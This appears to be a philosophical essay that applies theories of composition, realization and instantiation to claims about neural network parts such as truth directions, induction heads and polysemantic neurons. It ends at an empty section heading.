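# Whether the parts of a neural network compose or instantiate the computational properties of the whole

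## The parts of a neural network and the question about them

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected numerical units. Training on data, rather than a programmer, sets the strength of each connection. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Researchers who study their internal workings attribute abilities and properties to their parts, which raises an old question in the philosophy of science about how the properties of a whole depend on its parts.

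Researchers make claims such as "these attention heads together continue a repeated pattern" and "this direction encodes whether a statement is true." Both claims connect something inside the network with something a person can understand, but they involve different relations. According to the first, several parts working together make up an ability that none of them has alone. Philosophers call the relation between organised parts and what they make up composition. According to the second, a single pattern of activity carries a property. This points towards instantiation, in which a thing has a general property by having a more specific one, as a scarlet door is red by being scarlet. It is not obvious which relation holds between the pieces of a network and the computations that people ascribe to it, and readers can seldom tell from the wording of the claims.

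### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron in such a program holds one number at a time. To compute it, the program multiplies the number of each of several other neurons by a weight (a number set during training), adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The neuron's number, called its activation, changes from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. Neurons are arranged in layers, each of which takes its input from earlier ones. A layer's activation vector is the list of its neurons' activations for a given input.

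*God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a lay guide to the field, explains directions with the example of a researcher who gives a three-neuron network many inputs about cats and averages the activations to get [0.8, 0, 0.35]. If each neuron is one axis of a space, the line from zero to that point is a direction, and the three numbers are the weights it gives the neurons. The researcher can measure a new activation vector along this direction by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For [0.6, 0.5, 0.2], this gives 0.48 + 0 + 0.07 = 0.55. For [0, 0.9, 0.1], it gives only 0.035, even though the second neuron is very active, because that neuron has zero weight. Quite different activations can give the same value, as [0.25, 0, 1] also gives 0.2 + 0 + 0.35 = 0.55.

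Real activation vectors are longer, with 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, searched for truth directions in that model and three others. They gave the model statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded a layer's activation vector at the end of each statement. They then subtracted the average vector and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the weights that best separate true statements from false ones. That list of weights is the truth direction for that layer.

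A probe trained on plain affirmative statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia"), the same probe got the answers backwards between layers 4 and 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early probes had mostly picked up whether a sentence was affirmative or negative. For arithmetic, a usable direction appeared much later in the network than for simple facts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that a single axis does not always hold everything a trained probe can read, and that the shortfall grows with the share of facts the model cannot produce. A claim that a direction encodes truth therefore has to specify the layer and the kind of statement before anyone can assess it.

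Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running activation vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer has a block of neurons like those above, which works on one token at a time, and a set of attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how well the other tokens available to it match that token, takes a mixture of their contents weighted by the match, and adds the result to the token's own vector. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the residual stream at any layer is the starting vector plus everything that heads and neuron blocks have added so far. This makes it possible to credit each component with its own contribution.

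*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two attention heads that work as a pair. Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the next token's vector, so the vector at B includes information about A. At the second A, a head in a later layer matches A to that information and copies B, which makes B more likely as the next token. This works for any A and B, including random tokens that were never adjacent in the training data.

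Neither head could do this alone. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that B and the second A have no information in common before the first step, so the later head would have nothing to match. In the small model that *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) followed through training, the first-layer heads took on the copying role and the second-layer heads the matching role at about the same time, near training step 200, just as the model's error dropped. The name "induction head" is a bit misleading because it refers only to the later head, although the ability depends on both.

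A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a task together, like this pair. Barez and colleagues define it as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flows of information between them. A feature is a neuron, a direction or some larger region of activation space whose activity stands for something and which the network uses. A probe can find a direction that merely correlates with truth, so researchers test whether the network uses it by changing the activation along that direction and observing whether the output changes to match. Even when the test succeeds, the direction may not be the only representation. For example, researchers have located a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal in other places and forms.

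### Why single neurons respond to unrelated things

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. It also reports that when researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, about 1.7%. These findings suggested that networks were far from the simpler arrangement early researchers had hoped for, in which each neuron stands for one thing.

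The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by having features share neurons. For example, if neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread", then neuron 1 responds to both cats and chairs. The two need nothing in common, because the meaning belongs to the pair of neurons. Three neurons form only three pairs, so this code represents no more features than one neuron per feature would, but ten neurons form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. The drawback is that features can interfere with each other. If a cat and a chair appear together, all three neurons fire, exactly as they would for a chair and some bread. The code is therefore useful only if most features are absent most of the time.

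In real networks, which use graded activations rather than on-off pairs, the same idea takes a geometric form. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but when d is large it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. Readings along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other only slightly.

Researchers have observed polysemantic neurons, but superposition is only one possible explanation for them. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every feature. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped propose the superposition account, challenged it more broadly. Cammarata, quoted at length in *I Can See Everything*, argues that the field misread its main evidence. On this view, a famous neuron in an image model that seemed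 to respond to cats and cars was detecting a V shape. Other neurons had branched out from one meaning to related ones. For example, one that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs.

That is much higher than 1.7%, but the two figures measure different things. The 1.7% counts neurons in an old, small model for which a short machine-written explanation passed a statistical threshold, while the newer figure counts judgements about a neuron's main job in a much larger model. *I Can See Everything* also objects to the comparison, though it calls the work an important update. *The Beauty of Something Grown* accepts that Cammarata may be right about the finding and wrong about what it means. The outcome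 matters for composition and instantiation because, if unrelated features share neurons, a property such as "stands for cats" will usually be carried by a pattern across many neurons. If Cammarata is right, a single neuron can often carry it.

### Vehicles, contents and levels

"Feature" has a second ambiguity, since it can mean a piece of the network, such as a direction, or a piece of the world, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two meanings with a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. Vehicles act on other vehicles and eventually produce the output. Contents don't cause these interactions, but they make sense of why the vehicles interact as they do.

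In the truth-direction claim, the content is that a statement is true, and the vehicle is a level of activity along a direction. That activity is not itself true, just as the ink of a written sentence is not. If the direction has a property here, it is that of *representing* truth, or perhaps of varying with truth in a way the network uses. Any quality that a part shares with the whole would have to be a property of vehicles.

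"Level" also has more than one meaning. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for analysing an information-processing system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds. At the level of algorithm and representation, it may store numbers in decimal and add them digit by digit from the right, carrying when a sum exceeds 9, or it may use binary. At the level of implementation, gears or silicon circuits carry out these steps. A language model can be analysed in the same way. At the computational level, it completes sentences grammatically. At the level of algorithm and representation, it locates the subject, determines whether it is singular or plural, and chooses a matching verb. At the level of implementation, a certain set of neurons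 encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

Marr's levels describe the same object in more or less detail, rather than things of different sizes, though He and colleagues do not put it this way. Adding and adding-by-carrying are both things that the whole register does, and the first is the more general description. The gears are smaller things inside the register, and no gear adds. Williams and colleagues describe levels that do depend on size, with mechanisms nested within mechanisms. For example, a neuron in the brain fires because ion channels in it open and close. So "the lower level" may mean the same object in more detail, or it may mean the object's parts. Switching from the first meaning to the second without noticing changes the question from one that looks like instantiation to one that looks like composition.

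### What researchers hope to infer from the parts

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a network produces its behaviour by finding the causes inside it. According to Barez and colleagues, some want a complete causal account of the computation, while others are content with partial knowledge that helps them monitor or steer a model. Anthropic says one benefit of its work is that unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning become easier to detect. All of these aims involve drawing conclusions about the system people use from findings about its parts.

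Inferring a network's behavior from its parts sometimes succeeds. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it, a mistake that ordinary reliability testing had not revealed. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. But the prediction also requires some knowledge of how those neurons fit into the rest of the network. If nothing later in the network had used their output, they would have been just as sensitive to labels, and CLIP would have classified the apple correctly.

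Inferences about composition generally depend on how the parts are organised. We can't conclude from the fact that a model continues repeated patterns that any single head in it does so, or from a description of one head that the model does. He et al. make a similar point about flocking birds, which steer to the average heading of their neighbours, a rule nobody could discover by studying one bird. Instantiation requires no further facts about organisation, because anything that has the specific property already has the general one. But this conclusion applies only to the thing that has the specific property, so if that thing is a direction in layer 12, we can't yet conclude anything about the network.

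Philosophers drew the distinction between composition and instantiation for physiology, chemistry and the philosophy of mind, so applying it to neural networks extends it. Interpretability researchers also use the word "composition". *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, for example, attributes the copying mechanism to "the composition of these two head types", meaning roughly that the output of one head feeds into the other. Whether heads connected this way also compose an ability in the philosophers' sense depends on what that sense requires.

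## What it is for parts to compose a property of the whole

Endicott writes in *Developing the Explanatory Dimensions of Part-Whole Realization* that since about 2000, philosophers studying how parts give a whole its properties have mostly argued about Carl Gillett's theory. Gillett starts from explanations that scientists give. For example, chemists explain a diamond's hardness by the bonds between its carbon atoms. Another example is the ion channel, a protein in a cell's membrane that opens to let charged atoms through. Biologists explain its opening by the movements of its subunits, the smaller proteins that make it up.

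In The Brains Blog's *Understanding Compositional Explanations in the Sciences*, Gillett argues that compositional explanations all rely on a single kind of relation between parts and wholes. The relation is many-to-one, since many atoms make up one diamond and many subunits make up one channel. The parts and the whole are also qualitatively different, since no carbon atom is hard and no subunit opens. Yet they are "in some sense the same", because the channel's opening is not a separate event that the subunits cause a moment later. Gillett does not call this relation identity, arguing that many things can't be identical with one.

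Gillett makes the vague phrase "in some sense the same" more definite by talking about energy. The mass-energy of an ion channel is the combined mass-energy of its subunits, so adding the two together would count the same energy twice. Gillett calls this mass-energy neutrality. *Reduction, Emergence and the Metaphysics in Science* (Gillett 2025) describes the dispute that made the idea important. In the early twentieth century, vitalist biologists such as Hans Driesch held that digestion involved a special biological force or energy. After the discovery of enzymes, biologists could explain digestion through molecules, without a special force.

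### Filling a role together

Gillett calls what the parts do joint role-filling. A thing's role is whatever it does, or can do, that makes it the kind of thing it is. To count as the opening of an ion channel, for example, an event has to let ions through. Each subunit's role is only to shift its position. But the subunits surround a pore, and under the right conditions their shifts together widen it. Once they have all shifted, nothing else has to happen for the channel to be open. The subunits have jointly filled the role of opening, though none of them plays that role individually.

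Gillett distinguishes several relations of this type, depending on what the parts compose:

| What the parts compose | Gillett's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | Constitution | Bundled fibres make up a muscle |
| A property | Realization | The cells' small strengths, and the relations between the cells, give the muscle its strength |
| A power | Comprising | The atoms' powers to hold their positions under stress give a diamond its power to scratch glass |
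| A process or activity | Implementation | Connected cells contract and pull on each other, which makes up the muscle's contraction |

"Implementation" is an awkward name for the last of these, because in discussions of computation the word usually means the relation between a system and a computation it carries out. "Composition of activities" is a safer name for what Gillett means.

The distinctions matter because we need different relations to answer different questions. A list of a muscle's fibres explains what the muscle is, but not why it is strong or how it contracts. Similarly, a list of the attention heads in a circuit identifies the circuit's parts but doesn't explain how they produce an ability.

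Gillett's theory of properties is called "dimensioned" realization. It contrasts with "flat" theories, on which one property realizes another in the same object by having the same powers. Gillett rejects the flat view for cases like the diamond. According to the definition in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (Aizawa, 2022), properties of the parts realize a property of the whole if, under certain conditions, they together contribute powers in virtue of which the whole has the powers that define that property, and the reverse does not hold.

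Aizawa, who developed the theory with Gillett, illustrates it with a molecule of hydrogen fluoride. Fluorine attracts electrons more strongly than hydrogen does, so electrons gather at the fluorine end of the molecule and make it more negative than the other end. Chemists call this imbalance a dipole moment, and the two atoms' different pulls on electrons realize it. The clause about conditions is there because such relations can fail. For example, a light-sensitive protein in the eye absorbs its usual wavelengths only within a limited range of temperatures, and changes shape above that range.

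### Whether the whole has to differ in quality

According to Gillett's post on The Brains Blog, none of the parts that fill a role is similar in quality to the thing whose role they fill. That is true of the diamond, but it is hard to reconcile with the mass of a table. Suppose the top weighs 20 kg and each of the four legs weighs 2.5 kg. The table then weighs 30 kg, because mass is additive. *Explanatory Problems for Mass Additivity and Dynamics* (Perry 2023) explains additivity as the principle that a composite object's mass is the sum of its parts' masses. The legs and the table both have mass, and their masses differ only in amount.

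Gillett's own examples include a muscle's energy, which he explains by the combined energies of its cells. He describes those energies as jointly filling the role of the muscle's energy. Here too, the muscle and its cells have the same quality and differ only in the amount.

Gillett could reply, with some justification, that weighing 30 kg and weighing 2.5 kg are different qualities. *The squared mass ratios puzzle for comparativism* describes mass as a determinable, a general property with more specific versions, such as having a mass of 3 kg. No part of the table has the same specific mass as the table. But the reply saves the requirement by making it trivial. Gillett values differences in quality because they let scientists explain why something is hard without mentioning anything else that is hard, whereas the table's mass is explained entirely in terms of other masses.

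Composition is better understood as allowing a difference in quality without requiring one. Joint role-filling requires only that the parts fill the role together and that none fills it alone. The role of a 30 kg mass includes resisting a push to a certain degree. No leg does that by itself, but the top and legs do it together, and they can do so even if each leg has mass. Aizawa's wording is also weaker than Gillett's, since a note to the definition says only that the powers of the parts and the whole "may be" qualitatively distinct.

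So even if a part and the whole have the same quality, the relation between them may not be instantiation. The table has mass by having a mass of 30 kg, which is instantiation, and it has that mass because of the masses of its parts, which is composition.

### Aggregates and organised wholes

The table and the diamond also differ in how much the arrangement of the parts matters. The philosopher William Wimsatt proposed four tests for whether a property of a whole is merely an aggregate of what the parts contribute:

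- The property stays the same when parts trade places or when equivalent parts replace them.
- Adding or removing parts changes only the amount of the property.
- The property survives when someone takes the whole apart and regroups the pieces.
- The parts neither help nor hinder each other in producing the property.

The table's mass passes all four tests, and it would stay the same even if someone sawed up the table and weighed the pieces in a heap. The diamond's hardness does not pass them all, because although replacing one carbon atom with another makes no difference, rearranging the atoms into the loosely bound sheets of graphite produces something soft. Separating the atoms and letting them regroup at random would also be very unlikely to produce a diamond. Finally, the atoms hold one another in place, and Wimsatt's last test rules out that kind of cooperation.

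Passing the tests is a matter of degree. Endicott describes a scale that runs from pure aggregates, through composites with some structure, to mechanisms whose parts have specialised functions. Signalling between nerve cells is at the mechanism end, because no signal would get through if the molecules that carry it swapped places with the molecules that form the ion channels.

It would be natural to assume that aggregates share a quality with their parts and organised wholes don't, but the two distinctions come apart. Aizawa (2025), in *Singular Compositional Explanations*, discusses how the physiologists Hodgkin and Katz explained the speed at which the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane rises during an impulse. They attributed it to the number of sodium ions entering the fibre. This is close to simple addition, since more ions entering means a faster rise, but an ion crossing a membrane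 is not itself a rising voltage. A muscle's strength is the opposite case. Its cells have strength too, but their arrangement matters, because fibres side by side add their pulls together and fibres joined end to end do not. This gives four combinations:

| | Parts' contributions largely add up | Arrangement matters |
|---|---|---|
| Same quality in parts and whole | A table's mass | A muscle's strength |
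| Different quality | How fast a nerve fibre's voltage rises | A diamond's hardness |

Wimsatt's tests give different results for different properties of a transformer. A token's running vector is a sum of contributions, so a reading along a direction is also a sum. A reading of 0.55, for instance, might consist of 0.1 from the starting vector, 0.3 from a head and 0.15 from a neuron block. Adding these in another order gives the same total, and each contribution is the same kind of reading as the total, so the reading resembles the table's mass.

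The two heads that continue a repeated pattern are more like the diamond. They can't trade places, because the second depends on the first's output. If a small model had only this pair, removing either head would destroy the ability rather than halve it.

The sum is an aggregate only if we hold the contributions fixed, because what a later head adds depends on what earlier heads have written. Removing an early head takes away its own 0.3 and may also change several later contributions. Dividing a reading into shares therefore accurately describes what each component contributed, but can be a poor guide to the effect of removing one.

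### Composition, causation and compositionality

Philosophers usually distinguish composition from causation. Gillett contrasts a muscle pulling on a bone with protein molecules pulling on one another inside the muscle. The muscle and the bone are wholly distinct, and the muscle moves the bone over time by exerting a force on it. But when enough of the molecules' movements occur in the right arrangement, the muscle is contracting at that same time and place, and the movements exert no force on the contraction.

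Interpretability researchers use "composition" for cases where the output of one head feeds into another. This is causation, since one part of the network affects another part later on. But the two heads can also compose an ability in Gillett's sense. Gillett distinguishes explaining a contraction at a moment from explaining it over a period of time, and the longer explanation includes the relations among the parts' activities during that period. Similarly, the first head copies and then the second head matches, and the whole sequence makes up the continuation of the pattern. The causal link between the heads is therefore part of how they compose the ability.

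The philosopher Carl Craver has proposed a test for composition that asks, roughly, whether changing the parts can change the whole and changing the whole can change the parts. Gillett argues that passing this test is not enough for composition, because a vital force tied to certain molecules by a brute law of nature would pass it without being composed of them.

Compositionality in language is yet another idea, the principle that the meaning of a phrase or sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" use the same words but differ in meaning because of their structure. This principle is about meanings, whereas Gillett's theory is about things that act. If a model interpreted both sentences correctly, that would not show which parts of the network make up its ability to do so. Parts can also compose an ability that has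 nothing to do with meaning, as a muscle's cells compose its ability to contract.

### Objections to the theory

Polger and Shapiro, in *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization*, argue that Gillett's theory contradicts itself. They distinguish a property, such as hardness, from an instance of it, such as the hardness of this particular diamond. Gillett defines realization as a relation between instances. Philosophers also widely assume that some realized things are *multiply* realized, meaning they can come about through different lower-level properties. But this diamond's hardness can't recur, so it can't come about in different ways. If only instances are realized, then nothing can be multiply realized.

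Aizawa's version of the theory avoids the contradiction by holding that instances are realized, while a property is multiply realized when different sets of lower-level properties realize its instances. For example, neither a hydrogen molecule nor an oxygen molecule has a dipole moment, because in each, two identical atoms pull equally on the electrons. The strength of the pull differs between hydrogen and oxygen, so two different sets of properties give rise to the same absence of a dipole moment. Polger and Shapiro's argument works only if a single thing must be both realized and multiply realized, which Gillett and Aizawa need not accept.

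Polger and Shapiro's other complaints are harder to answer. They point out that grains of sand contribute to a pile in one way, carbon atoms to a diamond in another, and a lever and screw to a corkscrew in a third, so calling all of these "realization" hides the differences. They also find the theory empty, because saying that the atoms' properties realize the diamond's hardness only repeats that the hardness depends on the atoms. They think this is like explaining why a drug makes people sleepy by citing its power to make people sleepy.

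Aizawa responds to a later version of their criticism, that under the theory any variation among the parts counts as a different realization. People with normal colour vision can have slightly different versions of a light-sensitive protein in the eye, which differ in the wavelengths they absorb best and in their electrical polarity. Only the difference in absorption counts as a difference in realization, because polarity contributes nothing to the powers that define normal colour vision. This example shows that the theory is more selective than its critics suggest, but not that it can distinguish a pile of sand from a corkscrew. Drawing that distinction requires something like Wimsatt's tests, which could be added to the theory without abandoning any part of it.

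Endicott takes the charge of emptiness further. In Gillett's 2002 definition, the whole has its powers "in virtue of" those of its parts, but Gillett never defined that phrase. Without it, little remains beyond the claim that the parts determine the whole, which is compatible with brute, unexplained laws linking the two. In 2007 Gillett replaced the phrase with "comprising", which he defined by saying that some mechanisms "implement" others, but he left "implement" undefined too. Endicott quotes Gillett's reply that he aims to articulate the concepts scientists already use, and that these come in interlocking packages. Endicott objects that this only adds more terms to a circular definition.

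Aizawa answers a similar charge from other critics by saying that the parts explain the whole's property because they confer the powers that define that property. But the explanation now relies on "confer" where it previously relied on "in virtue of", and Aizawa's definition still contains "in virtue of".

Endicott is probably right that the definition explains nothing by itself. It may not have to, since chemistry explains a diamond's hardness and a definition of realization only has to pick out explanations of that type. Endicott's own definition does this explicitly. It requires the parts' properties to guarantee the whole's property under the background conditions and also to explain it, whether as an aggregate, a mechanism or something in between. This could make composition seem to depend on whether anyone understands it, but Endicott suggests it is enough that the parts would help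 someone understand the whole if an explanation included them. For neural networks, this definition has the practical advantage that anyone who claims certain heads compose an ability has to show how the heads' operations produce it, not just list the heads.

The theory also needs an account of levels. Aizawa counts a property as multiply realized only if the different sets of realizers are at the same scientific level. Otherwise pain would be multiply realized merely because both neurons and the molecules inside them realize it. The difficulty is finding a notion of level that can do this job:

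- If levels are broad strata of nature, with all cells below all organs, then a brain cell is at a lower level than the hippocampus (a brain region involved in memory) even if it is nowhere near the hippocampus and no part of it.
- If levels exist only inside a particular mechanism, there is no way to say that parts of two different mechanisms are at the same level. But multiple realization requires exactly that comparison, for example between the eyes of horseshoe crabs and those of vertebrates, in both of which active receptors dampen the activity of others.
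- If levels are a matter of size, the direct parts of a single mechanism can end up at different levels, since they may include both single ions and whole regions of membrane.

Gillett relies on what physiologists mean by "level" and refers to a fuller account from 2021. The problem matters more for the theory of multiple realization than for the theory of composition. We can establish that these atoms make up this diamond's hardness without comparing it to another diamond. The problem would matter more for showing that two networks realize the same ability differently, one with a pair of heads and the other with a large group of neurons. Layer numbers wouldn't settle the matter, because they give only the order in which the layers compute. A head in layer 20 computes later than a head in layer 2, but it is not at a higher level in Gillett's sense.

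### Whether the energy requirement applies to computation

Gillett built the theory on examples such as muscles, kidneys and crystals. In a review of *Scientific Composition and Metaphysical Ground*, a collection edited by Aizawa and Gillett, Bertrand warns that this approach risks giving scientists too much authority and generalising from unrepresentative cases. That worry is worth raising about computation, because it is unclear what mass-energy neutrality could mean there.

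By definition, the requirement applies only to things that have mass-energy. The chips that run a neural network have mass-energy, and when a chip stores an activation vector, the energy of the memory holding it is the combined energy of that memory's electronic components. But the number 0.8, a direction and an algorithm have no energy. Two chips can store the same vector using different amounts of energy, so measuring the energy would not reveal which vector a chip was holding.

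One response is that composition holds only in the hardware, but this has a serious drawback. The statement that two heads make up an ability would then be about transistors, and a head does not correspond to any fixed set of transistors. The same region of a chip can compute one head and then another, and a second copy of the model can run on a different machine.

This response also seems unnecessary. A particular run of a network on a particular machine is a physical process, and its computational steps are that same process described more abstractly. They add no energy of their own. Gillett uses the requirement to rule out extra ingredients such as vital forces, so a running network meets it. Gillett's theory is also explicitly about things that we pick out by what they do, which is how researchers identify heads.

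A theory of composition that relies on causal powers does not cover an algorithm considered apart from any physical machine. Endicott notes Polger's objection that abstract automata, which are machines specified only by their possible states and the rules for moving between them, are not defined by causal powers. The question of energy doesn't arise for them either.

Computation may offer a substitute for the energy requirement. Mass-energy neutrality is meant to ensure that the whole contains nothing its parts did not supply, and a transformer allows a similar check because the contributions to a token's running vector add up to the whole vector. This is only an analogy, and it works for vectors rather than abilities. The sum is complete when it includes every component, but researchers who describe a circuit usually attribute an ability to just a few components. Adding up vectors cannot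 show whether those few are enough, so researchers have to test how much of the ability remains when the rest of the network stops contributing.

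## What it is to instantiate a property

Philosophers often use "instantiate" to mean just "have". A ripe tomato instantiates redness because it is red. Endicott notes that they have also used it interchangeably with "realize", which makes it easy to confuse several relations. In all of these relations something has a property, but they differ in what the levels must share.

### Tokens and types

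The weakest of these relations holds between a token and its type. The sentence "the cat chased the dog" contains two tokens of the word type "the". A token only has to fit its type, and the relation doesn't require two levels.

In *Parts and wholes*, Craver uses the Gibson SG electric guitar as an example. The SG has two humbucker pickups, and so does Craver's own, although some SGs don't. Statements about a type describe what is typical of its tokens, so they can be wrong about a particular token. Confusing types with tokens can also lead someone from the true claim that this cell is a component of this hippocampus to the idea that all cells are at a lower level than all organs.

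Saying that a thing instantiates a property doesn't explain why it has that property. Endicott points out that emergentists, who attributed higher-level properties to brute laws of nature, also believed that things instantiate those properties. The number of things that have a property doesn't explain this either. *Realization, Multiple Realization, and Levels* distinguishes multiple instantiation, in which different things have the same property, from multiple realization, in which different lower-level properties give rise to it. Two molecules with the same mass and velocity are a case of multiple instantiation, but they don't realize heat in two different ways. Similarly, two copies of a language model that process the same text with the same activations are two instances of the same computation, realized in the same way.

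### Scarlet and red

Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates. The terms are relative, since red is itself a determinate of colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* quotes the philosopher Stephen Yablo's formula that P is a determinate of Q if being P is being Q in a specific way. This implies that anything with P must have Q, but that something could have Q without P. For example, everything scarlet is red, but a burgundy door is red without being scarlet.

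Those two conditions are not enough. Being red and round meets both, since anything red and round must be red, and something can be red without being round. But being red and round adds an unrelated property to being red, whereas being scarlet is a specific way of being red. Determinates at the same level of detail also usually exclude each other, and many can be compared by similarity, as red is closer to orange than to blue.

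In the three-neuron example, the vector [0.6, 0.5, 0.2] had a reading of 0.55 along the cat direction. A reading of 0.55 is a determinate of having a reading above 0.5. But under this restriction, having the vector is not a determinate of having that reading, because the vector amounts to that reading plus readings along two perpendicular directions, which could change independently. The vector is related to the reading as "red and round" is to "red". The layer still has the reading by having the vector, so this counts as instantiation in a broad sense, but the comparison with scarlet is inexact.

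Not everyone agrees that determinates literally share a quality. W. E. Johnson, who introduced the terms "determinable" and "determinate" in 1921, held that red and blue belong together because of the special way they differ, rather than because they partly agree. Gillett and Rives, whom the encyclopedia also quotes, think it extravagant to credit both a determinable and its determinate with causal powers when the determinate's powers are enough. Both views allow that a scarlet door is red, so the comparison between levels can hold on either view.

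### Playing a role

Some properties consist in having a feature that does a certain job. A device is a mousetrap if it has some feature that catches mice, whether a spring or a sheet of glue. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim understood realization this way. Endicott's *Flat Versus Dimensioned* gives the usual definition: a property G realizes a property F if a single object has both, F is the property of having some property that plays a certain causal role, and G plays that role.

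The standard example is pain. Suppose that being in pain means being in some state that is caused by tissue damage and causes wincing and avoidance. If the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres plays this role in people, then a person is in pain by having those fibres fire. Kim, quoted by Polger and Shapiro, says that the role property and the property that plays the role are "properties of the very same objects."

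The occupants of a role, unlike shades of red, need not resemble each other. A spring and a sheet of glue both catch mice but have little else in common. So on Kim's account the two levels share a bearer and a role, but need not be similar in any other way.

Polger and Shapiro object to describing realization as a relation between properties, because properties don't do anything. For example, the key itself, rather than its shape, opens the lock. They prefer to say that a physical thing realizes a property when it plays the relevant role. But they too treat realization as a relation within a level, so it doesn't relate parts to wholes.

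### Sharing powers

Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson developed a more general account, the subset view, which is based on powers. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024), Wilson uses "power" as shorthand for what having a feature contributes to a thing's effects. For example, a magnet attracts pins because it is magnetic, and it falls when dropped because it has mass. On the subset view, a property Q realizes a property P when one thing has both and the powers of P are among the powers of Q.

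In *The Subset View of Realization*, Towl imagines a physical property with six causal powers, A to F, that realizes a mental property with only E and F. C-fibre firing can cause wincing and avoidance, as pain does. It can also send current into an electrode or make a cell take up a tracer, and pain doesn't have those powers.

The view fits colours too. The encyclopedia describes a pigeon, Sophie, who pecks at anything red, and her cousin Alice, who pecks only at scarlet. Being scarlet is enough to get a peck from either bird, but being red is enough only for Sophie, so red has fewer powers than scarlet. Wilson (2024), in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, argues that functional roles, determinables and even organised mechanisms all guarantee that the higher-level property has only some of the powers of its base.

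Much of the subset view's appeal comes from a puzzle about mental causation. If C-fibre firing is enough to cause a wince, pain seems not to cause it, unless every wince has two complete causes, like a window that two children break with separate rocks at the same moment. On the subset view, a single power causes the wince, and it belongs to both pain and C-fibre firing. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, compares this to two people paying a bridge toll with a single $5 bill from a shared piggy bank.

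For this to work, the properties at the two levels must share a single power, rather than each having its own copy. Similar powers would not help, since two identical rocks thrown at a window in the same way would still be two causes, each enough to break it. Bennett thinks this treats powers as things we can count, which is hard to reconcile with Wilson's claim that "power" is harmless shorthand. Bennett presents this as a challenge rather than a refutation.

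It is also unclear why only certain sets of powers make up a property, a question Paolini Paoletti raises in *Not So Weak Emergence*. The definition doesn't explain why E and F belong together in Towl's example but A and D do not. Wilson mostly leaves this to scientists, though she welcomes one answer from Bellazzi's work on vitamin B12, which is that evolution can select the powers that make up a biological function. Any of four forms of the vitamin can perform its functions, and a single form can help make both DNA and blood cells. One state can therefore instantiate several properties at once without there being several bearers.

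Shoemaker found it natural to say that being scarlet is "in part" being red. Towl advises defenders of the subset view to drop this way of talking. It is especially confusing next to Gillett's theory, because it would make the higher-level property (being red) a part of the lower-level one (being scarlet), whereas in Gillett's diamond example the lower-level things are parts of the higher-level thing.

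### One object, or a part and a whole

In *Size levels*, Craver distinguishes levels of realization from levels of mechanism by whether the same object has the properties at both levels. In levels of realization, one object usually has both the realizing and the realized property. Craver includes Marr's three levels here because they all describe one system. Levels of mechanism instead relate a whole to its components. For example, a hippocampus is a component of a system for learning mazes, and its cells are components of the hippocampus.

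One way to tell composition from realization is to check for new powers. A mechanism can do things that none of its components can do. In Craver's example, two toothpicks stacked at right angles can act as a lever, although neither could alone. On the subset view, a realized property cannot bring a new power in this way, because all of its powers already belong to the property that realizes it.

An intermediate case, which Craver calls micro-realization, causes much of the confusion. In micro-realization, the organised collection of parts realizes a property of the whole. The temperature of soup is an example. An old cookbook apparently explained that a microwave oven makes molecules rub together and that the friction heats the soup. Craver, following the philosopher Paul Churchland, says this gets the relation wrong, because the motion of the molecules doesn't produce the heat as a further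 effect. The soup has its temperature in virtue of the average energy of that motion.

Micro-realization looks like composition if we focus on individual molecules, and like instantiation if we focus on all of them together. A single molecule is only a small part of the soup and has no average. But all the molecules in their arrangement take up the same space as the soup, and the average belongs to them collectively. Wilson counts such collections as lower-level even when they are as large as a rock or a person, because a reductionist may want to identify the rock with them.

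### Gillett's homuncular objection

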